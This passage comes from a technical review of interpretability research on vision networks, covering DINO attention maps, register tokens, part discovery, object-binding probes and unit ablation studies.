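The training objective is one explanation for the difference. Training on class labels rewards only the evidence that separates the classes, while a self-supervised task has no fixed list of classes. CRATE's scores rule out the strong version of this explanation, in which labels always prevent outlines in the last layers. But the objective clearly has an effect. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the small standard transformer scored 12.9 points higher when trained with DINO than with labels, a larger gain than CRATE brought. Those two networks also learned from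 different images, because the DINO network was trained on the smaller, 1,000-class version of ImageNet.

CRATE is the best evidence that architecture matters, since the networks in that comparison had the same pictures, labels and training schedule. But CRATE's architecture doesn't explain DINO's result, because DINO gets better outlines with standard attention. The table has no CRATE network trained with DINO's method, so it doesn't show whether combining the two would produce better outlines than either alone.

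The layer-by-layer results show that label-trained transformers do find the object in some layers. Caron and colleagues report similar evidence from DAVIS, a video benchmark. To carry an object's mask through a video, they matched each patch to the most similar patches in preceding frames. With 8-pixel patches, the label-trained network scored 66.0 and DINO scored 69.9. For attention masks from the same two kinds of network, the scores were 23.7 for label-trained and 44.7 for DINO. The measures differ, but the contrast suggests that labels affect the last attention map much more than they affect the spatial detail in the patch features.

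Work on artifacts in attention maps suggests why attention in the late layers moves to a few arbitrary patches, which none of the above explains.

### Artifact patches and register tokens

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues studied isolated bright spots that often appear in plain background in attention maps. The patch vectors at these spots have an unusually large norm, or length. The spots occurred in three popular models: DeiT-III, which learns from labels; OpenCLIP, which learns from captions; and DINOv2, which uses neither.

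*Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) reports a cut-off of 150 for a high norm in a 40-layer version of DINOv2. Patches that exceed it tend to look much like their neighbours when they enter the network, so they add little information of their own. Their final vectors are worse than ordinary ones for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but better for tasks about the whole picture. The usual interpretation is that the network reuses uninformative patches, such as a piece of sky, to store information about the whole picture.

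One such patch can make a mask much less accurate. In the nine-patch example, suppose the last patch lies in the background and its weight rises from .03 to .40, while the others shrink in proportion. The largest weights are now .40, .19 and .12. The 60% rule again keeps three patches, but only two are on the object. The object covers four patches, so the IoU falls from 0.75 to 2/5, or 0.40.

Darcet and colleagues added extra tokens, called registers, to the input. A register starts as a learned vector, corresponds to no patch, and gives the network somewhere else to store global information. Users of the trained network ignore the registers' outputs. They trained all three models with and without registers, and the attention maps were much cleaner with them. Darcet and colleagues use the cleaner maps to explain why registers also improved a method for discovering objects without labels.

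The repeating patterns in the label-trained network and CLIP fit this description well, since they also involve a few patches that receive attention in many heads and layers and change position from picture to picture. Walmer and colleagues identified the patterns from attention maps, so the shared cause is an inference. If the cause is the same, labels are not the root of the problem, because DINOv2 develops such patches without them. A shared cause would also make sense of the 32-pixel networks, which have a quarter as many patches and therefore fewer to spare for storage.

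Removing the artifacts does not require retraining. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues traced the large norms to particular neurons and edited those neurons' activations while the network ran, to imitate the effect of registers. This is stronger evidence about the cause than comparing separately trained networks, because the weights stay the same.

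How common the problem is depends partly on how outliers are defined. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers, which is about four in a grid of 196 patches. Every model has outliers under this rule, even one with clean maps, so the paper also compares the outliers with the other tokens by plotting how similar the tokens in each group are.

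### Loss of detail in long training

Long training also damages large networks in a way that registers do not prevent. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a successor to DINOv2 with about 7 billion weights. As training continued, the network kept getting better at classifying pictures, but its patch features became less useful for segmentation. Maps of how similar one patch was to all the others grew noisier, with high values at unrelated patches.

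Their remedy, called Gram anchoring, uses an earlier version of the network, from a stage when its patch features were still good. Let X be a matrix with one row for each patch, holding the patch's feature vector scaled to length 1. The product XXᵀ then lists the similarity of every pair of patches. With X₀ as the same matrix from the earlier network, the additional loss is

‖XXᵀ − X₀X₀ᵀ‖²

This keeps the pattern of similarities close to the earlier one but lets the vectors change, so the network can keep improving at other tasks. The result concerns patch features and does not show that the CLS attention maps decline and recover in the same way.

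### Heads that divide up the picture

Even with registers, the heads of DINOv2 often attend to nearly the same region, usually near the centre. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) added two losses that push different heads towards different regions. For each training picture, they draw a random box and find the heads in the last layer that attend most strongly to it. They switch off the other heads and scale up the outputs of the selected ones to compensate. For example, if 4 of 16 heads remain, they multiply those heads' outputs by 4.

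The method uses two losses to make the outputs of a student and a teacher network agree, both based on a random box in the image. For the first loss, the teacher receives only the contents of the box, while the student receives the whole image but uses only the attention heads that attend most to the box. For the second, the teacher receives the image with the box blanked out, and the student uses the heads that attend most to the area outside the box. Because the boxes are random, the method needs no information about where objects are.

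In one picture of doughnuts in front of a box, every head of the ordinary DINOv2 network attended at least partly to the box. After training with the inside loss, some heads attended mainly to single doughnuts, and adding the outside loss also produced a head for the box. When each head's maps are averaged over all the ImageNet validation pictures, different heads favour different positions in the frame, unlike the leg and face heads in CRATE, which specialize by content. Nozawa and colleagues write that their heads also keep their existing specialization by content.

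The scoring method averages all the heads in the last layer, which avoids having to choose one, and keeps the patches with above-average weight. All the labelled objects in a picture count as one foreground. The table gives the mean IoU for three sizes of network, all with registers.

| Network size | ImageNet pictures, DINOv2 | With both losses | PASCAL VOC, DINOv2 | With both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
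| Base | 68.3 | 69.3 | 62.2 | 63.0 |
| Large | 63.7 | 67.3 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Giant | 63.4 | 67.6 | 58.3 | 61.3 |

The two losses help at every size, but the ordinary base network still does better than either of the larger networks with the losses added, so much of the gain makes up for a decline that comes with size. The losses also have to be used together. In the large network, either one alone left the IoU almost unchanged. On one PASCAL VOC set, a separate method using that network located an object in 58.6% of pictures with neither loss, 42.0% with the outside loss alone, and 61.6% with both.

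Spreading attention over the picture makes the network worse at recognizing the main subject. In the large network, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 81.7% to 80.3% when the label came from the most similar training pictures, and from 82.6% to 81.8% with a linear probe. Nozawa and colleagues suggest that this happens because ImageNet pictures usually have one dominant object near the centre, where the ordinary heads already attend. In searches for similar COCO pictures, the ordinary network did better when a single vector represented the whole picture (54.2% against 52.7%). The new network did slightly better when the user marked an object and only the heads attending to it stayed active (55.9% against 55.2%).

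## Object parts in the patch features of vision transformers

DINO's attention maps mostly separate an object from its background. Researchers divide the object further, into parts such as heads, legs or wheels, by comparing the network's vectors for individual patches. Amir, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors*, showed that grouping similar vectors gives recognizable parts without further training.

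### Clustering patches from many pictures

The method runs a set of pictures through a frozen DINO network. For every patch it takes the key, the vector that determines how much other tokens draw on that patch. It then pools the keys from all the pictures and groups them with k-means. This algorithm starts with *K* centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. The aim is to make the following sum small, where xᵢ is the feature of patch *i* and cₖ is a centre:

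Σᵢ minₖ ‖xᵢ − cₖ‖²

The first round separates objects from backgrounds. To decide which clusters belong to objects, the method averages the attention from CLS over each cluster's patches in each picture. A cluster counts as foreground if this average exceeds a threshold in enough pictures. K-means then runs again on the foreground patches alone, and the new clusters are the parts. A last step adjusts their borders to the pixels.

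When the method grouped patch features from about 1,500 pictures of animal faces into ten clusters, one cluster covered the ears, another the foreheads and another the whiskers, across different kinds of animal. The method can also work with only two pictures, as it did when it marked the tires, spokes, frame and saddle in pictures of a bicycle and a unicycle.

The training signal affects what the clusters correspond to. Amir and colleagues compared DINO with a label-trained transformer of the same architecture, trained on the same pictures. They took ten pictures from each of five animal categories and projected the last layer's keys onto a plane, keeping similar keys close together. DINO's keys grouped mainly by body part across species, while the label-trained network's keys grouped mainly by species, regardless of body part. They judged this from the plot, but it fits Walmer and colleagues'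 finding that features averaged over whole objects matched categories better in the label-trained network.

### What the user chooses

K-means returns as many clusters as the user requests, whether or not the features fall naturally into that many groups. Amir and colleagues set the number of clusters in the first round automatically but chose the number of parts by hand. The user also supplies a set of pictures with similar objects, sets the thresholds for the foreground vote, and names the results.

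What the patch features represent also depends on the layer. In DINO's shallow layers, patches are similar mostly because they are in similar places in the frame, so clustering them would give regions such as "top left". Middle layers combine position with meaning, and in deep layers meaning dominates. The best layer therefore depends on the task. When Amir and colleagues matched corresponding points between 360 pairs of pictures, keys from layer 9 gave 52.3% correct matches and keys from layer 11, the last, gave 47.1%. Keys also did much better than value vectors from the same network in a test of finding objects shared by several pictures, with a mean IoU of 79.5% compared with 49.2%.

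The similarity between, for example, the ears of different animals emerges without part labels, but the list of parts depends partly on the number of clusters the user chooses. Methods that don't need this number support the distinction. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, matched patches between pairs of pictures by the distance between their features. They also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. When the patches are coloured by these components, the same colour appears on the ears of cats, dogs and rabbits, and on the wheels of bicycles and cars.

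### Blurred features where two parts meet

Part clusters often extend into neighbouring parts. Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, attribute this to the patch grid, because a square patch on the border between a bird's head and body contains pixels of both. They examined 26,459 foreground patches from PartImageNet using DINOv2 and found that 21.9% contained pixels from more than one part.

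For each part, they averaged the features of patches that lay almost entirely inside it. They then compared every patch with these averages and turned the similarities into shares that add up to 1. Entropy measures how ambiguous a patch is. It is 0.47 bits for a patch with shares of 0.9 for "head" and 0.1 for "body", and 1 bit for a patch with 0.5 for each. Patches farther from the nearest part border tended to have lower entropy (a rank correlation of −0.38) and a larger gap between the two parts they most resembled (+0.36).

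These correlations are moderate, and mixed pixels may not be their only cause. Patches near a border more often come from small parts such as ears, and attention mixes information between neighbouring patches even when each patch lies within a single part.

Their remedy, Part-DINO, takes borders from the picture instead. It uses differences in brightness to find edges, and divides the object along these edges into about 500 small regions. It then clusters the regions by their average DINO features. It also uses SAM3, a successor to Segment Anything, to remove the background. The table compares Part-DINO with the clustering method of Amir and colleagues. Rawlekar and colleagues either reran that method or took its scores from earlier work. Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much information a patch's cluster gives about its annotated part. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures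 how often the clusters and the annotations agree on whether two pixels belong together, corrected for chance. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

| Method | Birds, 16 parts: NMI | ARI | PartImageNet, 50 parts: NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch clustering | 50.6 | 26.1 | 37.8 | 16.5 |
| Patch clustering with SAM masks | 56.9 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| Part-DINO | 65.5 | 46.0 | 30.1 | 65.4 |

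On birds, the regions clearly improve results beyond the gain from the masks. When Rawlekar and colleagues drew the region borders from differences between DINO features instead of brightness, NMI fell from 65.5 to 56.4, which supports their view that DINO places borders poorly. On this PartImageNet set, however, most of the gain in ARI comes from the masks, and NMI drops by ten points when regions replace patches. Rawlekar and colleagues call the drop slight and attribute it to NMI favouring many small, pure clusters.

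The number of clusters also affects the scores. With the same features, patch clustering with masks has an NMI on birds of 39.8 with 4 clusters and 56.9 with 16. Part-DINO needs no training of its own, but its foreground comes from SAM3, which learned from masks, so its full results do not show what a network can do without segmentation labels. The finding about blurred patches does not depend on SAM3 in this way, because it concerns DINOv2's features and uses masks only for measurement.

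### A network built to produce parts

Clustering happens after training, in a network that was not designed for it. In *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers*, Yang, Neskovic and colleagues (2026) changed the network itself so that some of its tokens would come to represent parts. For this they used register tokens, which Darcet and colleagues had introduced to clean up attention maps.

In RATS, patches cannot attend to each other directly. Each attention step has three stages:

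- Each register collects information from the patches as a weighted average.
- The registers exchange information among themselves.
- Each patch collects information from the updated registers.

The larger version has 192 registers, 16 for each of its 12 heads. With 196 patches, an ordinary head computes 196 × 196 = 38,416 weights between patches, while a RATS head computes 16 × 196 + 16 × 16 + 196 × 16 = 6,528 weights. All information passing between patches must go through the 16 registers, which encourages each register to summarize a coherent region. Training uses the DINO loss, applied to the average of the registers instead of to CLS, and adds no term for parts.

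To obtain regions, Yang and colleagues measure the similarity between each register and each patch in the last layer, smooth the resulting maps, and assign each patch to its most similar register. Comparing networks of the same size class, they report a mean IoU 12 points higher than that of AdaSlot, the strongest earlier method, in which a set of vectors competes to represent the contents of an image.

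| Network | Regions available | Mean IoU, five collections | Mean IoU, PartImageNet | ARI, five collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 12 | 21.7 | 25.8 | 7.9 |
| RATS | 12 | 32.1 | 41.1 | 22.0 |
| AdaSlot | 33 | 27.5 | 30.7 | 19.3 |
| RATS | 33 | 37.3 | 46.9 | 21.1 |
| RATS | 192 | 39.5 | 48.8 | 19.6 |

The 12-point gain comes from comparing 192 registers with AdaSlot's 33 tokens. With 33 each, the gain is 9.8 points. The IoU here lets several predicted regions count towards the same true region, which favours finer divisions because small pieces rarely cross a border. ARI penalizes needless splitting, and by that measure the 192-register version is only 0.3 points ahead of AdaSlot. For two of the five datasets, SAM 2.1 generated the "true" regions, which need not be parts. The strongest evidence is on PartImageNet, where people drew the parts and RATS leads by 16 points with equal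 numbers of tokens.

Yang and colleagues also built a dictionary of 4,096 typical register vectors and named each entry after the annotated part its registers attended to most often. One entry for car tires also responds to bicycle wheels. On average, the most common part accounts for only 32% of an entry's registers, compared with 15% for a random baseline. The entries reflect the kind of object at least as much as the kind of part. Averaged entries for birds' heads have a similarity of 0.84 to those for birds' bodies, but only 0.27 to those for the heads of two-legged animals.

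The architecture forces information through a fixed number of tokens, so region-like tokens are expected. The choice of regions can count as emergent, because nobody specified it and a bottleneck does not guarantee good regions. Another design that also compressed the patches into a small set of vectors scored 20.2 in a smaller network, below ordinary DINO at 21.8 and RATS at 26.6. RATS is therefore evidence that DINO's training can produce part-like tokens when the architecture provides suitable ones, but not that an ordinary transformer has a token for each part. Yang and colleagues caution that the regions follow what tends to appear together in pictures, and may not be parts that people would name.

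### Features from a sparse autoencoder

K-means gives each patch a single label, but a patch can show an ear, brown fur and an edge at once. A sparse autoencoder can describe such combinations. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first, which stays fixed. From a patch feature *x*, it computes a list of values

z = max(0, Wx + b)

with one value for each entry in a dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more entries than *x* has numbers. The autoencoder then rebuilds the feature as a weighted sum of dictionary vectors dᵢ, plus a constant vector *c*:

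x̂ = c + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts W, b, c and the dictionary to make this loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes large values of *z*, so most entries stay at zero for any one patch. Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the largest values and set the rest to zero.

Suppose *x* is (3, 4), *c* is zero, and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild *x* exactly as 3 times the first entry plus 4 times the second, for a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 times the third entry, for a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the lower penalty, so if ears often produce vectors in the direction of the third entry, the autoencoder is likely to learn an entry for that direction. Researchers then name an entry after looking at the patches where it is active. They also choose the layer, the dictionary size and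 λ, so the features depend on their choices, just as clusters do.

Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, applied this approach to DINOv2 and examined which dictionary entries different tasks use. Segmentation relied on entries for boundaries. This is compatible with the blurred patches in the Part-DINO study, since a feature can indicate that a border runs through a patch without showing which side the patch belongs to.

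Other tasks used different entries. Depth estimation used three families of cues available in a single picture. Classification used what Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" detectors, which respond to the area around an object rather than to the object itself. A feature can therefore help identify a rabbit without marking any part of it. Entries specific to register tokens captured properties of the whole scene, such as lighting and motion blur.

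Fel and colleagues also question whether concepts are best described as directions. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so its output is a weighted average of value vectors, and the network adds up the outputs of several heads. Fel and colleagues propose that a patch feature is a sum of such averages, for example one near "rabbit" among animals, one near "brown" among colours and one near "fluffy" among textures. A concept would then be a region around a landmark, whereas the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder treats it as a direction along which a feature can grow without limit. Their evidence for this geometry is only initial. If it holds, a dictionary entry named "ear" may describe the region of ear patches only roughly.

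### Which head belongs to which legs

In a picture of two horses, part clusters put both heads in one group and all eight legs in another. They do not show which legs go with which head. Researchers call the grouping of features into individual objects binding. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested for it with a probe that takes the features *x* and *y* of two patches and predicts whether they belong to the same object:

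P(same) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

Here *W* is a learned matrix, *b* is a learned number, and σ turns the result into a probability. The probe multiplies the two patches' features because a linear probe, which gives each patch a number and adds the two numbers, can't reliably tell whether two patches are on the same object. Suppose patches *a* and *a′* are on one horse, and *b* and *b′* are on another. The correct pairs, (*a*, *a′*) and (*b*, *b′*), then have the same total score as the wrong pairs, (*a*, *b*) and (*a′*, *b′*), because both totals contain the same four numbers. A linear probe therefore can't score both correct pairs high and both wrong pairs low. Multiplying makes this possible if, for example, some direction in the features has the value +1 on the first horse and −1 on the second, because the product is then +1 within a horse and −1 between horses.

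Li and colleagues trained the probe on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with outlined objects. The table gives the probe's accuracy at the best layer of each of four transformers of the same size. A depth of 0 is the start of the network and 1 is the end.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised, crops and hidden patches | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Standard transformer | Class labels | 84.2% | 0.39 |
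| CLIP | Captions | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% | 0.13 |

Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. A threshold on the distance between the two feature vectors reaches 77.2%. DINOv2's 90.2% is well above both baselines, but MAE's result is hardly better than always answering "different". Yet in the tests by Walmer and colleagues, MAE's attention maps outlined objects almost as well as DINO's. Finding the foreground and telling its objects apart are evidently different abilities, or at least MAE does not store the information for telling objects apart in a form this probe can read. The networks were also trained on different images, so the training task may not explain the whole difference.

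The probe could succeed partly by recognizing classes, since a patch of dog and a patch of chair can't belong to the same object. Li and colleagues found that the probe, which compares patches directly, worked better than one that first predicts each patch's class. They also tested DINOv2 on a picture of two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. The early layers grouped similar surfaces, the middle layers separated the individual objects, and the late layers increasingly grouped all the cars together.

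The network probably uses position to separate the identical cars. Without different position vectors, patches with the same pixels would produce the same queries, keys and values, and attention would give them the same output. In DINOv2, a probe for a patch's coordinates became much less accurate around layer 21 of 24, after the cars had begun to merge. Li and colleagues suggest that the network discards position once it is no longer useful.

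To test whether the network uses this information, they took the component of each patch feature that the probe uses at layer 18 and shuffled it between patches. They then retrained simple segmentation layers on the altered features. The mean IoU fell from 35.1% to 28.2% for separating individual objects and from 44.1% to 39.2% for classes. DINO's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead replaced the component with its average over each true object, the IoU for individual objects rose to 37.0%.

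These changes are in the expected direction. But shuffling any large component of the features would probably do some damage, and the experiment did not test shuffling a random component of the same size for comparison. Li and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

The overall accuracy also hides large differences between objects. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trained similar probes on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. In the same-object pairs, the probe was right for 97.5% of those on objects covering 2 to 4 patches, but only 61.6% of those on objects covering 64 or more. The main reason is distance. For objects of similar size, the probability of answering "same" falls as the patches get further apart, roughly as

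P(same | d) = a · e^(−d/λ) + c

where *d* is the distance in patches. For DINOv3 on COCO pictures, λ was about 5.5 patches and *c* about 0.43, so the part that depends on distance shrinks by 63% every 5.5 patches. CLIP showed the same pattern. Some decline is unsurprising because neighbouring patches tend to have similar features, as Singal acknowledges. The size of the decline also depended on the type of probe, although all three types showed it.

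The part that does not depend on distance seems to reflect the class of an object more than its individual identity. The probe recognized two objects as different 12 to 13 percentage points less often when they belonged to the same class, even after Singal matched the pairs for distance or object size. With a threshold on plain feature similarity, the gap was only 5 to 6 points.

However, the probe grouped parts with their wholes, matching a mug's handle to the rest of the mug as often as it matched two patches elsewhere on the mug. For the two horses, this suggests that the network links a head to the neck beside it fairly reliably. The link between the head and a hind leg is weaker if the horse fills much of the picture, and a second horse nearby makes mistakes more likely.

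## Whether the network relies on these units

A unit can match an object well without affecting the network's answer. Its IoU measures the overlap between its activation map and the object's mask, and the map depends only on the layers up to that unit. If every weight from a lamp unit to the next layer were zero, the unit would still score well for lamps, but removing it would not change the classifier's answers.

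Ablation directly tests whether a network relies on a unit. Researchers fix the unit's output, usually at zero, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and measure how much worse the network performs. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did this for object classes and found that only about nine of 256 units had a clear effect on any one class. Later studies removed units from other image classifiers, and researchers disagreed about whether the most selective units are the ones that matter.

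### Removing units from a scene classifier

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a VGG-16 network trained to classify images into 365 types of scene. They labeled the 512 units in its last convolutional layer with visual concepts, using a version of Network Dissection that takes its masks from a segmentation model.

Unit 150 responds to airplanes, with an IoU of 0.09. None of the training labels was "airplane". Five were related to aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but pictures with these labels do not always contain an airplane. On ImageNet, which the network had not been trained on, a threshold on the unit's highest activation separates the two airplane classes from the other classes with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

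Bau and colleagues tested how much the classifier relies on the units by setting them to zero one at a time and ranking them by how much each removal reduced accuracy on a given scene class. They then removed groups of units without retraining the network. They used training pictures to rank the units and separate pictures to measure the effect of removing groups, so chance errors in the test set could not make a unit look important.

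The table gives the results for "ski resort". The first column of figures is the accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, with the two groups weighted equally. The second is the accuracy at choosing the right class out of 365.

| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
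| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Chance | 50% | 0.27% |

The four units most important for recognizing ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network can hardly recognize ski resorts without the top 20 units, but it does so nearly as well as before with only those 20. Across all classes, removing the top 20 units for each class lowered accuracy for that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

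The top 20 units for ski resorts also help the network recognize other scenes. Removing them lowered accuracy over all classes by 0.7 points, from 53.3% to 52.6%, and a single class out of 365 can account for at most 0.27 points of that, so other classes must have lost accuracy too. Some sharing is unavoidable because the network has only 512 units. With 20 top units for each of 365 classes, each unit appears on about 14 lists on average. Bau and colleagues also found that units among the top four for many classes tended to match a named concept better than units that mattered to one class or none.

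The researchers found that the same units were involved when the network made mistakes. They altered a picture of a ski resort, by amounts too small to see, until the network classified it as a bedroom. The alteration weakened the responses of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and strengthened the responses of units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 altered pictures, the units whose responses changed most were those identified by ablation as important for the original class and the wrong one.

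### Trees and doors in an image generator

The second half of the 2020 study is about a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces images instead of classifying them. Its generator learns from unlabelled photographs to turn lists of random numbers into images that resemble those photographs. A unit in the generator cannot detect an object in the image, because it is active before the image exists. If its activation map matches the location of the trees in the finished image, the unit may help draw them.

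Bau and colleagues tested whether a generator trained on photographs of churches relies on such units. They ranked the units in one early layer by how well each matched trees in the output, and set the top 20 to zero. Tree pixels fell by 53.3% over 10,000 generated images. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them. The generator had evidently computed more of the building than the original picture showed.

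The researchers also switched units on. Forcing 20 door units to a high value at one position in the layer usually added a door there, with a size and style that suited the building. This worked especially well where there was already a window. The same change almost never produced a door when applied to a tree or the sky.

The door units influence the picture but do not fully determine it, because later layers combine their activations with the surroundings. Removing the 20 tree units left nearly half of the tree pixels, so other units must also help to draw trees. In a generator trained on kitchens, a unit that matched windows was inactive in some images with large windows.

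### Selective units and average accuracy

Two years before the study of ski resorts, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had reached a conclusion that seems to contradict it. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

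Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero and compared each unit's selectivity index with the rise in the network's loss. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective units also did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units might mislead researchers about how networks work.

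Ablation can show only what a finished network depends on. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need to learn selective units at all. They added the average selectivity of the units, S, to the training loss:

L = −log P(y) − α · S

A negative α penalizes selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty lowered the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about two points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested.

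The penalty could cause selectivity to move from single units to combinations of them. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity. Those sums also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest selectivity they found hardly changed. The check is therefore weakest in late layers, where object detectors are most common.

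Both studies also measure a unit's preference for a class, which is different from detecting an object. Suppose a unit detects trees perfectly, so that it is equally active for the 50 of 100 scene classes that contain trees and silent for the rest. Its selectivity would be only about 0.34, and a penalty on selectivity would not necessarily remove it. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features and that their results might not extend to it.

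### How both results can hold

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied to Morcos and colleagues in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by measuring the drop in accuracy for each class separately. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on scenes, accuracy over all 365 classes fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points.

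When every class has the same number of test pictures, the overall drop in accuracy from removing a unit is the average of the drops in each class. With 100 classes, removing a selective unit that lowers accuracy by 30 points in one class and leaves the others unchanged lowers overall accuracy by 0.3 points. Removing an unselective unit that lowers accuracy by half a point in every class lowers overall accuracy by 0.5 points. The unselective unit therefore looks more important by overall accuracy, even though the largest drop in any one class is 60 times greater for the selective unit.

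Like Morcos and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units lowered overall accuracy less. But removing these units caused larger losses in the class most affected. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, while no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

Overall accuracy can even rise when removing a unit hurts one class, if other classes improve enough. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that removing selective units made the network worse at the units' own category but better at others. In the example with 100 classes, a gain of 0.4 points in each of the other 99 would total 39.6 points, which outweighs the 30 points lost in the class that depended on the removed unit.

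Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the effect, because some class will always do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random directions, using the rotation that Bau and colleagues used in 2017. They rotated the layer's activations, set one of the resulting numbers to zero, and rotated back. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy this way than when they removed an actual unit.

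What a unit detects also helps predict which class loses the most accuracy when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained five AlexNets from different random starting weights. They then trained a simple classifier on the units of three networks to predict this class from a unit's IoU scores for all the concepts. The classifier chose the right class out of 365 for 38.67% of the units in the other two networks.

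This settles most of the dispute about trained networks. Morcos and colleagues were right about average accuracy, but that does not make selective units unimportant or the study of them misleading. Leavitt and Morcos's result still stands, because a network can rely on its bed unit even though another network could learn the task with less selective units. Selectivity may also matter more at some stages of training than at others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) concludes that it is important for learning in the early epochs, the first passes through the training pictures.

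### What ablation can get wrong

Removing one unit at a time can understate a unit's importance if other units are redundant with it. If either of two bed units is enough to identify a bedroom, accuracy falls only when both are removed. The three person units in the 2014 scene network may be redundant in this way. Removing units in groups reduces this problem. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a class, and after ten removals accuracy on that class had fallen by more than 40 points on average. Removing random units made almost no difference.

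Training can also spread information over more units. When Zhou and colleagues applied 50% dropout to AlexNet's fifth layer, fewer units in that layer were interpretable. Removing a single unit from it then lowered accuracy on the most affected class by much less than before, but removing one from the layer below lowered it by more.

A network may recover from losing units if it can adjust its weights. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) removed units with large weights from image classifiers and then continued training. The networks could not fully recover from losing the top 10%, almost entirely because that group included the top 0.1%. Further training restored performance when other high-weight groups were removed. Ablation without retraining therefore measures how much a network currently relies on its units, though the task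 may not require all of them.

The effect of ablating a unit also depends on the value that replaces its activation. If zero is far from the unit's normal activations, setting it to zero gives later layers input unlike what they received in training, and the resulting damage is weak evidence of what the unit does. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), a study of language models, recommends mean ablation, which uses the average activation over a set of inputs, or resample ablation, which uses the activation from a different input. Both usually keep the network closer to its normal range.

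Replacing a unit's output with its average can do more damage than setting it to zero, as Morcos and colleagues found in their convolutional networks. A likely reason is that these units output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative, so zero is a common value for them, whereas a constant average indicates that the feature is weakly present everywhere.

Later parts of a network can also respond to an ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes neurons in language models that counteract an earlier component. When researchers remove that component, these neurons stop counteracting it, so the output changes less than the component's own effect would suggest.

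An ablation may do damage because of the size of the disturbance rather than the loss of information. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on whole blocks of MambaVision, a network that combines attention with Mamba blocks, which pass information along the sequence of patches. They replaced a block's output *x* with its average x̄, which changes the signal by x̄ − x. For comparison, they applied the same change at the same place but shuffled it across the channels, which kept its size exactly but removed its correspondence to what the block had computed.

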